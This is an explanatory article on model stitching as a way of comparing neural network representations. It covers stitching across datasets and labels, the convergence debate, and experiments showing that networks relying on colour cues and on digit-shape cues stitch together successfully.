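# Model stitching between networks trained on unrelated tasks or datasets

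## What is model stitching, and why is it read as evidence of shared representations?

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks at some depth, joins the early layers of one to the late layers of the other through a small trainable layer, and measures how well the combined network works. If it works about as well as an intact network, researchers usually conclude that the two networks had learned similar internal representations. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the procedure for image classifiers. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) independently developed it into a general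 tool for comparing networks.

### Layers, activations and representations

An image classifier processes an image in stages called layers. The first layer turns the image's pixel values into a new set of numbers, each later layer transforms the numbers from the layer before it, and the last layer outputs one score per class (cat, truck, ship). The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are its activations. Written as a list, they form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per output. A network's representation at a layer is the function that maps each input to its point.

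Training adjusts a network's weights only to make its final scores correct, without specifying what the middle layers should compute. Two runs of the same training program from different random starting weights therefore end with different weights. Neuron 40 in one network may detect what neuron 12 detects in the other, or no single neuron may detect it, so the two networks' activations can't be compared number by number. When Lenc and Vedaldi fed the early activations of one classifier into the late layers of another without any adjustment, the result misclassified more than 99% of test images. They wanted to know whether such networks really represent different content or represent the same content in different forms.

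### The procedure

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, call the network supplying the early layers the sender and the network supplying the late layers the receiver. Other papers use the terms bottom and top, front and end, or source and target. Stitching a sender $A$ to a receiver $B$ works as follows.

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ at which to cut. Keep the sender's layers up to and including $\ell$, written $A_{\leq \ell}$, and the receiver's layers after $\ell$, written $B_{>\ell}$.
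2. Freeze both parts, so that none of their weights can change.
3. Insert a small new layer $s$, the stitch, between them.
4. Run labelled examples (the stitching data) through the whole chain and adjust the weights of the stitch alone.
5. Test the result on examples held back from step 4, and compare its score with that of the intact receiver.

The stitched model is then the composition

$$F(x) = B_{>\ell}\big(s(A_{\leq \ell}(x))\big).$$

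Researchers usually repeat this at many layers, so one pair of networks yields a curve of scores rather than a single number.

In convolutional networks, the standard type for images until recently, the stitch is normally a 1×1 convolution. The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid of positions, and at each position there are several channels, each of which records how strongly some feature is present there. If $a_{uv}$ is the vector of channel values at position $(u,v)$, the 1×1 convolution computes

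$$z_{uv} = W a_{uv} + b$$

with the same matrix $W$ and the same offset $b$ at every position. A map of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is called affine. For 64 channels on each side it has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 adjustable numbers.

Such a stitch can reorder, rescale, add together or discard channels, but it cannot move information between positions or, on its own, compute anything non-linear, such as "channel 3 is active and channel 7 is not". Bansal and colleagues illustrate why the first restriction matters with an example in which the positions of the grid are scrambled. A stitch free to apply any rotation to the whole activation vector could unscramble them, and the scrambled representation would then count as no worse than the original. A 1×1 convolution cannot undo the scrambling, so stitching with one reveals the damage. In a transformer, which splits its input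 into pieces called tokens, the equivalent is a single affine map applied to every token (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*).

Bansal and colleagues added batch normalisation, a rescaling of each channel, before and after the convolution, which makes training easier without making the stitch more expressive. They also tried wider convolutions, up to 9×9, which mix neighbouring positions, but this hardly changed the test error for two networks that differed only in their random initialisation. Stitches are affine by convention, but some recent work uses non-linear ones. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joins large vision models with a two-layer non-linear network.

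There are two main ways to train the stitch. Task loss matching adjusts it until the output of the stitched model is right:

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(F(x),\, y\big)\big],$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident classification, and $y$ is the true label (a hard label). A variant replaces $y$ with $B(x)$, the intact receiver's own scores for the same input (soft labels), so that the stitched model learns to imitate the receiver, mistakes included. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two variants gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that they can behave differently.

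Direct matching ignores the output altogether and asks the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations at the join:

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s(A_{\leq \ell}(x)) - B_{\leq \ell}(x) \big\|.$$

Direct matching needs no labels. With an affine stitch and squared distances, it is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. It is also the harder test to pass. When Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks that differed only in their random initialization, task loss matching recovered nearly all the accuracy of a ResNet-20 (a small convolutional network), while direct matching did clearly worse and its accuracy collapsed at several layers. Most published claims that networks are compatible rely on task loss matching.

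### Measuring success

Bansal and colleagues express the result as a stitching penalty, the error of the stitched model minus the error of the intact receiver:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathcal{L}(F) - \mathcal{L}(B).$$

If the receiver alone misclassifies 7% of test images and the stitched model misclassifies 9%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. Low is good, and a negative penalty means that the receiver does better with the sender's early layers than with its own. (Their definition has a slip of sign here. They write that the sender's representation is at least as good as the receiver's when the penalty is "non-negative", where the subtraction requires zero or less. Elsewhere in the paper they treat negative penalties as improvements, so the intention is clear.)

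Papers differ on how small the loss in performance must be. In their summary of results, Bansal and colleagues count networks as close if stitching adds up to 3 points of error in one comparison and up to 5 in another. Mai and colleagues require the drop to be negligible. Smith and colleagues are stricter, calling two networks stitch-compatible at a layer only if the stitched model equals or beats the baseline accuracy, which is normally the receiver's.

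A failed stitch is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because training may have missed a good stitch. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitches between one pair of networks from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares solutions. The least-squares starts consistently did well, but some of the random starts got stuck at poor accuracy. The measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the best stitch could achieve.

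Two networks' activations can also be compared directly, without training a stitch. The best-known measure for this, centred kernel alignment (CKA), scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. Bansal and colleagues object that such measures cannot distinguish features the network uses from features it ignores. Appending 1,000 channels of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though the original features are all still there, whereas a stitch can give the noise zero weight. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to keep accuracy high while lowering CKA. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. Stitching measures functional similarity, that is, whether one network's representation can replace another's for a given task, so the result always depends on the task.

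### From a working stitch to similar representations

The argument from a low penalty to similar representations is rarely written out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The stitched model performs about as well as the intact receiver.
2. The receiver's late layers did not change, so the stitch must be giving them activations that they could already use.
3. The sender's layers did not change either, so whatever distinguishes one input from another at the join was already present in the sender's activations.
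4. The stitch is too weak to create compatibility. It can only re-express the sender's activations through an affine map.
5. So the compatibility was already there: up to an affine map, the sender's activations matched the receiver's in everything the task requires.
6. So the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways.

The first premise is a measurement, and the next two follow from freezing the weights. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, that the stitch does not create the compatibility itself. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a control in which the sender was an untrained network with random weights. If a stitch could create compatibility, it should have done so here too. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. It was low at the earliest layers, which they took to mean that trained early layers behave much like random ones, and CKA also showed this similarity.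 They contrast stitching with retraining every layer above the cut, a more permissive procedure that can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

The control is sensible, and a later paper, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025), also proposes stitching from a random network to measure how much unwanted learning the stitch does. But the control shows only that a stitch cannot make up for a sender that has learned nothing. It leaves open what a stitch can do with a sender that has learned something else. The same paper also bounds the error of a stitched model in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. That bound supports inferring successful stitching from similarity, but the argument above infers similarity from successful stitching.

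The last step, from 5 to 6, is easy to miss. Bansal and colleagues say that stitching compares representations only in the directions that matter for a low loss. But they also hold that two networks with the same architecture and very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Many readers have taken a successful stitch to mean that both networks extract the same information from their inputs, which Smith and colleagues dispute.

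### The convergence claim

If the inference holds, stitching can help show whether separately trained networks learn similar representations. Bansal and colleagues describe two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own internal representations, incompatible with those of other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike, "all successful models end up learning roughly the same internal representations". They predicted that, under the second scenario, one could plug the early layers of one successful network into another without much loss in performance, and that early layers from a better network should improve a worse one.

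Their results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks learn similar representations. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random start on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested six architectures, including a five-layer network, a 164-layer network and a transformer. At every layer, the stitched models had test errors close to those of the originals. Networks that had learned features from ImageNet photographs without labels also stitched into a network trained with labels, though error rose by up to 5 points. Results for senders trained on coarser or noisier labels were more mixed, though still favourable in the early layers.

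In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach one another whatever the training objective, dataset or kind of data (images or text), and that the common endpoint is a statistical model of the reality that produced the data. They describe this as the Anna Karenina scenario plus a claim about what the shared representation reflects. One reason they offer is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. They cite the stitching experiments of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues among their evidence. For their own measurements, they compared which images each of 78 vision models places nearest to a given image, rather than stitching models together, and found that the models that did well on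 more tasks agreed more with one another.

The claim that successful networks end up with largely the same representations therefore does not depend on stitching. Other evidence has also narrowed it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider networks score higher on common similarity measures by chance alone, and that deeper ones score higher because they have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After they corrected for both effects, the convergence trend in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours survived. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no agreement on what networks would be converging to. Stitching remains the functional test in this debate. For instance, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*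 (2026) stitches together networks that predict how an environment will change and checks whether a planner can still reach its goals with the result, because representations with matching geometry cannot necessarily be used in the same way.

### Which examples train the stitch

When the two networks learned different tasks, the experimenter must choose which labelled examples to use, a choice that doesn't arise when both learned the same task. This choice determines what a low penalty means.

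Lenc and Vedaldi took their stitching data from the receiver's task. One of their senders had learned to recognise scenes from the MIT Places collection and their receiver had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, so they trained and tested the stitch on ImageNet photographs with ImageNet labels. This design tests whether layers trained for one task preserve the information that a network trained for another task needs. A low penalty means that the sender passes on enough detail to separate classes it was never trained to separate.

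Smith and colleagues started instead with a task that both networks could already solve. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own background colour, so every 0 is on red, every 1 on green, and so on. The sender had learned from images where only the colour predicted the label, and the receiver from images where only the digit did. Each classified the matched images with over 98% accuracy. By training the stitch on the matched images, they tested a narrower question, whether stitching can distinguish two networks that reach the same answers from different cues (the patterns in the input that a network uses to decide). A weakness of this design is that a sender that sorts by colour may still pass some information about the digit's shape to the stitch, and the receiver could be using that information.

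To close it, they took the stitching data from the sender's task and assigned its classes arbitrarily to the receiver's outputs. Here the sender was trained only on plain patches of colour and the receiver only on grey digits. The experimenter assigns red to the output "0" and green to "1", then trains the stitch on colour patches until the receiver's late layers produce those outputs. The stitching data contains no digits, so there is no shape to leak. This design tests whether the receiver's frozen late layers can sort inputs unrelated to what they learned. It cannot show whether the sender carries the information the receiver normally uses, because by construction the sender carries none of it.

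The meaning of the penalty also changes. An intact digit classifier can't be meaningfully scored on patches of colour, so Smith and colleagues compare the stitched model's accuracy on the sender's task with the receiver's accuracy on its own task. This baseline is demanding, but the two scores come from different tests, so an easy sender's task can produce a negative penalty without any improvement in the representation.

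## What did the first experiments across datasets and label sets find?

Between 2014 and 2021, three groups stitched together networks trained on different photographs or different labels. Each group used stitching data from the receiver's task. Senders cut near the input could usually replace the receiver's early layers with almost no loss in performance, but most did worse when cut deeper.

### Different photographs

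Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet as the receiver. It has five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5) and three further layers, and was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Intact, it misclassified 43% of the validation images. They replaced its early layers with those of three senders, whose structures were similar but not identical to AlexNet's. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, another on MIT Places, whose photographs are labelled by scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, and the third on a mixture of the two datasets. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each stitched model misclassified.

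| Sender's training data | Conv1 | Conv2 | Conv3 | Conv4 | Conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Places and ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Places | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The ImageNet sender is a control because it was trained on the receiver's own task. Stitching it at Conv5 still results in a penalty of 7 percentage points. The Places sender's penalty at Conv5 is 22 points, and subtracting the control's 7 leaves 15 points for the change of training data and task. The same subtraction gives 0 points at Conv1, 1 at Conv2, 4 at Conv3 and 8 at Conv4.

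The mixed sender was never more than 3 points worse than the control, so learning scenes as well as objects did little harm. The lack of ImageNet training hurt the Places sender.

Even the worst of these results is far better than random guessing, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time with 1,000 classes. With the Places sender stitched at Conv5, the right class was among the five highest scores for 61% of images, compared with 80% for intact AlexNet. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that all the features they tested were compatible to some extent.

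Csiszárik and colleagues tried a larger change of subject, from everyday objects to faces. Both of their networks were Inception V1, a deeper convolutional network with blocks named 3a to 5b. The sender was trained on ImageNet and the receiver on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. For comparison, they stitched two CelebA networks that had started from different random weights.

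The experiments measured relative accuracy, which is the stitched model's accuracy divided by the receiver's. It was high for the ImageNet sender, falling from 99.77% at layer 3a to 97.02% at layer 5b. For the two CelebA networks, it stayed close to 100% throughout.

These figures look better than they are, because many of the attributes are rare or very common. Always guessing the commoner answer for each attribute is right 80.5% of the time. The receiver's own accuracy is 91.86%, so guessing already has a relative accuracy of 80.5 / 91.86 = 87.63%. Csiszárik and colleagues give this baseline and tell readers to keep it in mind, but they don't correct their figures for it. The correction asks what share of the receiver's advantage over guessing survives the stitching. If $r$ is the relative accuracy of the stitched model and $b$ is that of guessing,

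$$\text{share kept} = \frac{r - b}{1 - b}.$$

For layer 5b this gives (97.02 − 87.63) / (100 − 87.63) = 9.39 / 12.37, or about 76%. For layer 3a it gives about 98%, so the early result hardly changes. But the apparent 3% loss at the last layer is about a quarter of what the receiver had learned beyond guessing. The stitched model at 5b is right about 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the receiver, so it makes about a third more mistakes.

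The table below applies the correction at every layer, for both task loss matching and direct matching.

| Layer | CelebA sender, relative accuracy (task loss) | ImageNet sender, relative accuracy (task loss) | ImageNet sender, share kept (task loss) | ImageNet sender, share kept (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 99.88% | 99.77% | 98% | 82% |
| 3b | 99.86% | 99.62% | 97% | 67% |
| 4a | 99.85% | 99.41% | 95% | 82% |
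| 4b | 99.84% | 99.22% | 94% | 74% |
| 4c | 99.87% | 98.88% | 91% | 62% |
| 4d | 99.91% | 98.42% | 87% | 47% |
| 4e | 100.01% | 98.21% | 86% | 54% |
| 5a | 100.07% | 97.49% | 80% | 66% |
| 5b | 100.08% | 97.02% | 76% | 64% |

Direct matching between the two CelebA networks kept about 90% or more of the advantage at every layer. Between the ImageNet and CelebA networks, it kept less than half at layer 4d, where task loss matching kept 87%. So an affine map could turn the ImageNet activations at that layer into something the receiver could use, but the least-squares map to the receiver's own activations worked far less well. Part of this gap may arise because direct matching also fits details of the activations that don't affect the receiver's output.

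Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from these scores. Each score is an average over 40 attributes, so a sender could preserve most of them and lose a few entirely with little effect on the average. Also, block 5b is the last one before the classifier, so very little of the receiver remains after it. The 76% therefore roughly measures how well a simple linear classifier could predict face attributes from ImageNet features.

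### The same photographs with different labels

Both studies changed the photographs and the labels together, so it is unclear which change hurt performance. Bansal and colleagues changed only the labels. Their receiver was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained in the usual way on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Their senders had the same design and learned from the same images, but with less informative labels. One learned only to tell animals from objects. Three others learned from training sets in which 10%, 50% or 100% of the images had random labels. They then stitched each sender to the receiver and tested the result on the ordinary ten-class task.

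In the animal-versus-object sender and the two trained on partly random labels, the first half of the layers did as well as the corresponding layers of a normally trained network, but the match did not extend through the later layers. The sender trained on entirely random labels did not match the normal network even in the first half.

The animal-versus-object result is the most informative of these. Those labels did not require the sender to separate cats from dogs, yet its activations halfway through the network still contained enough detail for the receiver to separate them about as well as usual. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) found that such detail can survive even at the last layer. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until the activations of images with the same label were nearly identical. They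 could still recover the original ten classes from the small remaining variation by clustering, which groups nearby activations without using labels.

This helps explain how a sender can pass on distinctions that its labels ignored, since an affine stitch can magnify a small difference. But a given receiver may not be able to fully use a difference that clustering can find, and the later layers of the animal-versus-object sender fell short.

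If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten classes, a tenth of them were correct by chance. The sender with 50% random labels therefore still had about 55% correct labels, while each of the nine wrong classes accounted for only about 5%. That sender was learning the normal CIFAR-10 task from poorly labeled data, so its success is little evidence about networks trained on unrelated tasks.

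A network trained on entirely random labels can fit them only by memorising, because there is no general rule to learn, but it may still learn something about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that such training aligns a network's weights with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the images vary most. Networks pre-trained this way then learned a new task faster than networks starting from scratch, though specialisation in the later layers could hide this benefit. This result is compatible with the failed stitch because they let the whole network adapt to its new task, whereas stitching freezes the sender and requires its activations to be usable after a single affine map.

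Bansal and colleagues also tested senders trained without labels, using the self-supervised methods SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. These methods train a network to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. All three senders were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs, and the receiver was a ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs with labels. Stitching raised the error only slightly at every layer.

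In a smaller version of the experiment on CIFAR-10, the penalty for a SimCLR sender was at most 3 points, in the same range as for a second network trained with labels from a different random initialization. Stitching also worked in the other direction.

On the same CIFAR-10 images, a sender trained without labels could replace the receiver's layers at any depth, while senders trained with coarse or noisy labels could do so only in the first half. A likely reason is that coarse labels encourage the late layers to merge images that the receiver must tell apart, and random labels encourage them to separate images that belong together. Self-supervision trains the network to tell individual photographs apart, which does not directly encourage either effect. If that is right, the late layers fail when their training works against the receiver's classes, not simply when the training method differs.

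### Generic early layers and specialised late ones

All three groups interpreted their results similarly. Lenc and Vedaldi called the first two layers "generic image codes" and described Conv5 as more specific to the task. Csiszárik and colleagues noted that stitching across datasets worked best at the lower layers. Bansal and colleagues suggested that the first few layers learn features useful for many tasks, such as curve detectors. They presented their results as evidence that different ways of training lead to similar representations in the early layers, and left open which tasks this holds for.

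Evidence from outside stitching supports this reading. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places. They ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half centred on objects and half on scenes, and recorded which 100 images activated each layer most strongly. At an early layer, 55 of the ImageNet network's top 100 images came from ImageNet, as did 47 of the Places network's. The networks differed clearly from the fourth convolutional layer onwards, and near the output the figures were 78 and 24. The Places sender's penalty in Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment grows over much the same layers.

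The controls also rule out a simpler explanation. A deeper cut leaves fewer of the receiver's layers to make use of whatever arrives, so one might expect accuracy to fall with depth for any sender. But two CelebA networks stitched together without loss at every depth, and the ImageNet sender lost far less than the Places sender. The larger fall comes from what the sender learned. (In several experiments by Smith and colleagues, accuracy rises with depth instead, because the stitching data comes from the sender's task and its late layers have already separated the classes.)

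However, "generic" could mean two things. The early layers of the two networks may have learned the same features, or they may simply have kept most of the image's content, so that a receiver with nearly all its own layers left could work from either network's output. Bansal and colleagues' untrained sender had a low penalty at the earliest layers even though it had learned nothing. The perfect result at Conv1 is therefore weak evidence that training on scenes and training on objects lead to the same features.

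The middle layers are better evidence because the Places sender did only 4 points worse than the ImageNet sender at Conv3 and 8 points worse at Conv4, whereas random early layers usually stitch much worse as the cut gets deeper. Lenc and Vedaldi did not report results for an untrained sender, though, so the control has to come from a different architecture.

It is also unclear what a successful stitch does. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined small ResNets at layers of different depth. Accuracy was high when the sender's layer came later in its network than the receiver's layer did in its own, even when the two were far apart. This is odd if the stitch restores the activations that the receiver normally gets, because the receiver then repeats work that the sender has already done. They hypothesised that stitches find different representations that happen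 to give similar results.

Their experiments raised this doubt without using networks trained on different tasks. The gap between task loss matching and direct matching in the ImageNet-to-CelebA results fits their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. If they are right, a low penalty at Conv3 shows that the receiver can use the sender's activations, but not that the two networks perform the same computation up to that point.

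### What the datasets have in common

Different datasets can still be related. Places and ImageNet both consist of photographs of the everyday world, and scenes are largely made up of objects. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of photographs step by step, leaving only what the Places network needed to classify the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs, and paintings remained in 81% of art gallery photographs.

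They also asked crowd workers to name what individual units in each network responded to. The Places network had more units that detected whole objects than the ImageNet network did, although it was never trained on object labels. Features learned for objects were also useful for scenes. A linear classifier using the ImageNet network's features recognised 40.8% of scenes correctly, compared with 50.0% for the Places network itself.

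Lenc and Vedaldi's Places sender had therefore probably learned a good deal about objects, but its poor result at Conv5 may reflect which objects it had learned about. Beds and bookcases help identify rooms, but ImageNet's classes include many breeds of dog, and telling a basset from a rottweiler helps little in classifying scenes.

An ImageNet sender has been trained on many images of faces before it is stitched to a CelebA face network, although these two datasets look further apart. Only 3 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in images from other classes, such as chairs and beer bottles. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used a face detector and crowd workers to mark every face in the collection, and found 562,626 faces, in 17% of the images.

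That exposure may not matter much. The same researchers trained networks on ImageNet with the faces blurred or covered, then trained them further on CelebA. These networks did about as well on face attributes as networks first trained on the original images. More general features of photographs, such as edges, textures and shading, seem to be enough. But further training lets a network learn features it lacked, which a frozen sender can't do. Stitching a sender trained on the blurred images to a CelebA receiver would be a more direct test.

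In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, senders and receivers learned from the same images, or from images drawn from the same collection, and only the labels or the training method changed. Across the three studies, every trained sender whose data, labels or training method differed from its receiver's had learned from natural photographs, so the results don't show whether a successful stitch depends on this common content.

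## Can networks that rely on different cues be stitched together?

Networks that rely on different cues can be stitched together, at least if they are small image classifiers. Smith and colleagues joined the early layers of a network that recognises background colours to the later layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the combination was more accurate than the digit network alone. They built images in which they controlled the patterns, because nobody knows exactly which patterns an ImageNet or Places network uses, so photographs can't settle the question. Smith and Marcu (2024) had already made the same argument in a workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*.

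### Shortcut learning

A network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to detect grass. It will then do well on similar photographs but fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The network adopts a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails when conditions change. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

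Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the training images: the shape, the position and the number of white pixels. Test images with the same layout can't distinguish between these rules, because all three give the right answers.

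Larger models still have this problem. *SpurLens* (2025) found that language models that accept images were still highly susceptible to such cues. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) found that several robot-control models followed the camera viewpoint instead of the written instruction when the two had always occurred together in training.

Two networks can score equally well even if one relies on a shortcut and may fail in new conditions, so a comparison method that could tell them apart would be valuable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed doing this by comparing internal representations, for instance those of a suspect network and a baseline. Some measures can distinguish such networks in some cases. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared networks by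 which inputs they represent as similar, and found that a trained network resembled an untrained one more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature. Smith and colleagues point to constructed cases in which that kind of measure fails too.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Smith and colleagues made four versions of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They turned the digits white, put them on coloured backgrounds and varied each background by a random 10% so that a network could not rely on exact colour values.

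| Dataset | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on the colour that belongs to it | Digit and colour agree |
| Digit | Digit on a random colour | The digit |
| Colour | Digit on a random colour | The colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour, no digit | The colour |

They trained ResNet-18 networks on each version and named each network after its dataset. The Digit network was the main receiver. They cut the networks at five points: before each of the four residual blocks (groups of convolutional layers with connections that skip over some of them) and before the final linear layer. They trained and tested the usual 1×1 convolutional stitch on Correlated images. This imitates the situation of a researcher who has one dataset, does not know it contains a shortcut, and wants to compare two networks that both do well on it.

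At every join, the stitched models were more accurate than the intact Digit network. The table gives accuracy on Correlated test images, averaged over five random initialisations, for the join before the first residual block.

| Network | Intact | As sender to the Digit receiver | As receiver from the Digit sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.978 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Correlated | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
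| Colour-Only | 0.686 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| Colour | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The intact Digit network makes 22 mistakes per 1,000 images. With the early layers of the Colour or the Colour-Only network it makes one, a stitching penalty of −2.1 percentage points. (The two figures for the Digit network stitched to itself describe the same set-up, so the gap of 0.001 between them gives a rough idea of chance variation.)

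This join is weak evidence on its own. The sender's part ends before the first residual block, so it consists of one convolution and some pooling, and it probably preserves most of the image's content whatever the sender learned. The deeper joins are stronger evidence. At the join before the final linear layer, the Colour sender supplies everything except the last step of classification, and the stitched network is still more accurate than the intact receiver. Across the Correlated, Colour and Digit senders, the lowest accuracy at any join was 0.984, compared with 0.978 for the intact receiver.

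### What happens when a network is stitched to itself

When Smith and colleagues cut the Digit network and stitched it back together, its accuracy also rose, from 0.978 to 0.995 at the first join. The representations on either side of the cut already matched, so the identity map, which leaves every activation unchanged, would have aligned them and kept accuracy at exactly 0.978. The extra accuracy must come from something the stitch learned from its training data.

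Smith and colleagues conclude that the stitch adds capacity. This contradicts the fourth step of the usual argument, that a stitch is too weak to create compatibility. The stitch could have helped by letting the Digit network use colour, which was a useless cue in its original training but a perfectly reliable one in the stitching data. It could also have acted as extra training, since the networks had been trained for only four epochs and the stitch was trained for ten.

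A check with VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network without skip connections, favours the first explanation. When Smith and colleagues stitched one Digit-trained VGG19 to itself using Digit images, accuracy stayed close to the intact network's at every layer. When they used Correlated images, in which colour predicts the label, accuracy rose. They tested only one network, and its design differs from ResNet-18's, so the result doesn't rule out some benefit from extra training in the ResNet-18 case.

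The self-stitching result also changes what should count as success. Stitching the Digit network to itself removes 17 of the 21 mistakes per 1,000 that the Colour sender removes, so the Colour sender's advantage at this join is 0.4 points over the self-stitched network instead of 2.1 over the intact one. The Colour sender still passes, but most of the apparent improvement does not come from it. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions, plots self-stitching scores beside those of the intact networks, which makes this correction easy to see.

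### Contradictory rankings

Stitching was attractive compared with CKA partly because a negative penalty seemed to show that the sender had the better representation. Smith and colleagues tested this by swapping the two networks' roles.

This reasoning leads to a contradiction. It implies that the Colour-Only representation is better than the Digit representation, because the Colour-Only layers raise the Digit receiver from 0.978 to 0.999, and also that the Digit representation is better, because the Digit layers raise the Colour-Only receiver from 0.686 to 0.985.

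This is the only clear contradiction at the first join. The Digit layers leave the Colour receiver at 1.000, the maximum, and lower the Correlated receiver from 0.999 to 0.981, which agrees with the ranking from the other direction. Smith and colleagues report gains for the Colour and Correlated receivers only at particular layers. The Colour-Only network also started low partly because it had never seen a white digit, and the Correlated test images all contain one. Training a stitch on those images lets the combined model adapt to them, so a gain over the intact receiver can come from the new training data as easily as from a better sender.

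Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer a way to remove the contradiction. They argue that a stitch in one direction establishes only a one-way relation, namely that the sender's activations contain all the information about the label that the receiver's do. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are functionally similar for a label $Y$ only if this holds both ways:

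$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0.$$

Here $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ is the information about the label that $Z_2$ adds once $Z_1$ is known. On this view, if stitching succeeds in both directions, the two representations are equivalent for the task.

But the same definition makes it clear why the test can't separate colour from shape. If $Z_1$ already determines the label, no uncertainty remains for $Z_2$ to reduce:

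$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) \leq H(Y \mid Z_1) = 0,$$

where $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains given $Z_1$. On Correlated images, colour determines the label and so does the digit's shape. A representation that held only colour and one that held only shape would therefore count as functionally similar, with nothing else in common.

Their practical score leads to the same result. It divides the stitched model's accuracy by the receiver's and takes the lower ratio from the two stitching directions. For the Digit and Colour-Only networks the ratios are 0.999 / 0.978 = 1.02 and 0.985 / 0.686 = 1.44, so the score is 1.02, just above its intended range of 0 to 1.

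A defender of stitching could reply that this is the correct answer, because stitching measures functional similarity and colour can substitute for shape on this task. That defence succeeds, but the defender must then give up the inference that Smith and colleagues attack, which is that two networks extract the same information from their inputs if they can be stitched together.

### Does the receiver treat the senders alike?

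Accuracy might hide differences that are visible inside the receiver. Smith and colleagues looked for them by measuring the numerical rank of the activations at the receiver's first layer after the stitch. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the singular values of the activations' covariance matrix, largest first, then

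$$\text{rank} = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i > 10^{-3}\,\sigma_1 \,\}.$$

For joins before the second and third blocks, the rank was clearly different with the Digit sender than with the Correlated sender, although both stitched models were accurate. The paper presents this as further evidence that the receiver processes the two senders' activations differently.

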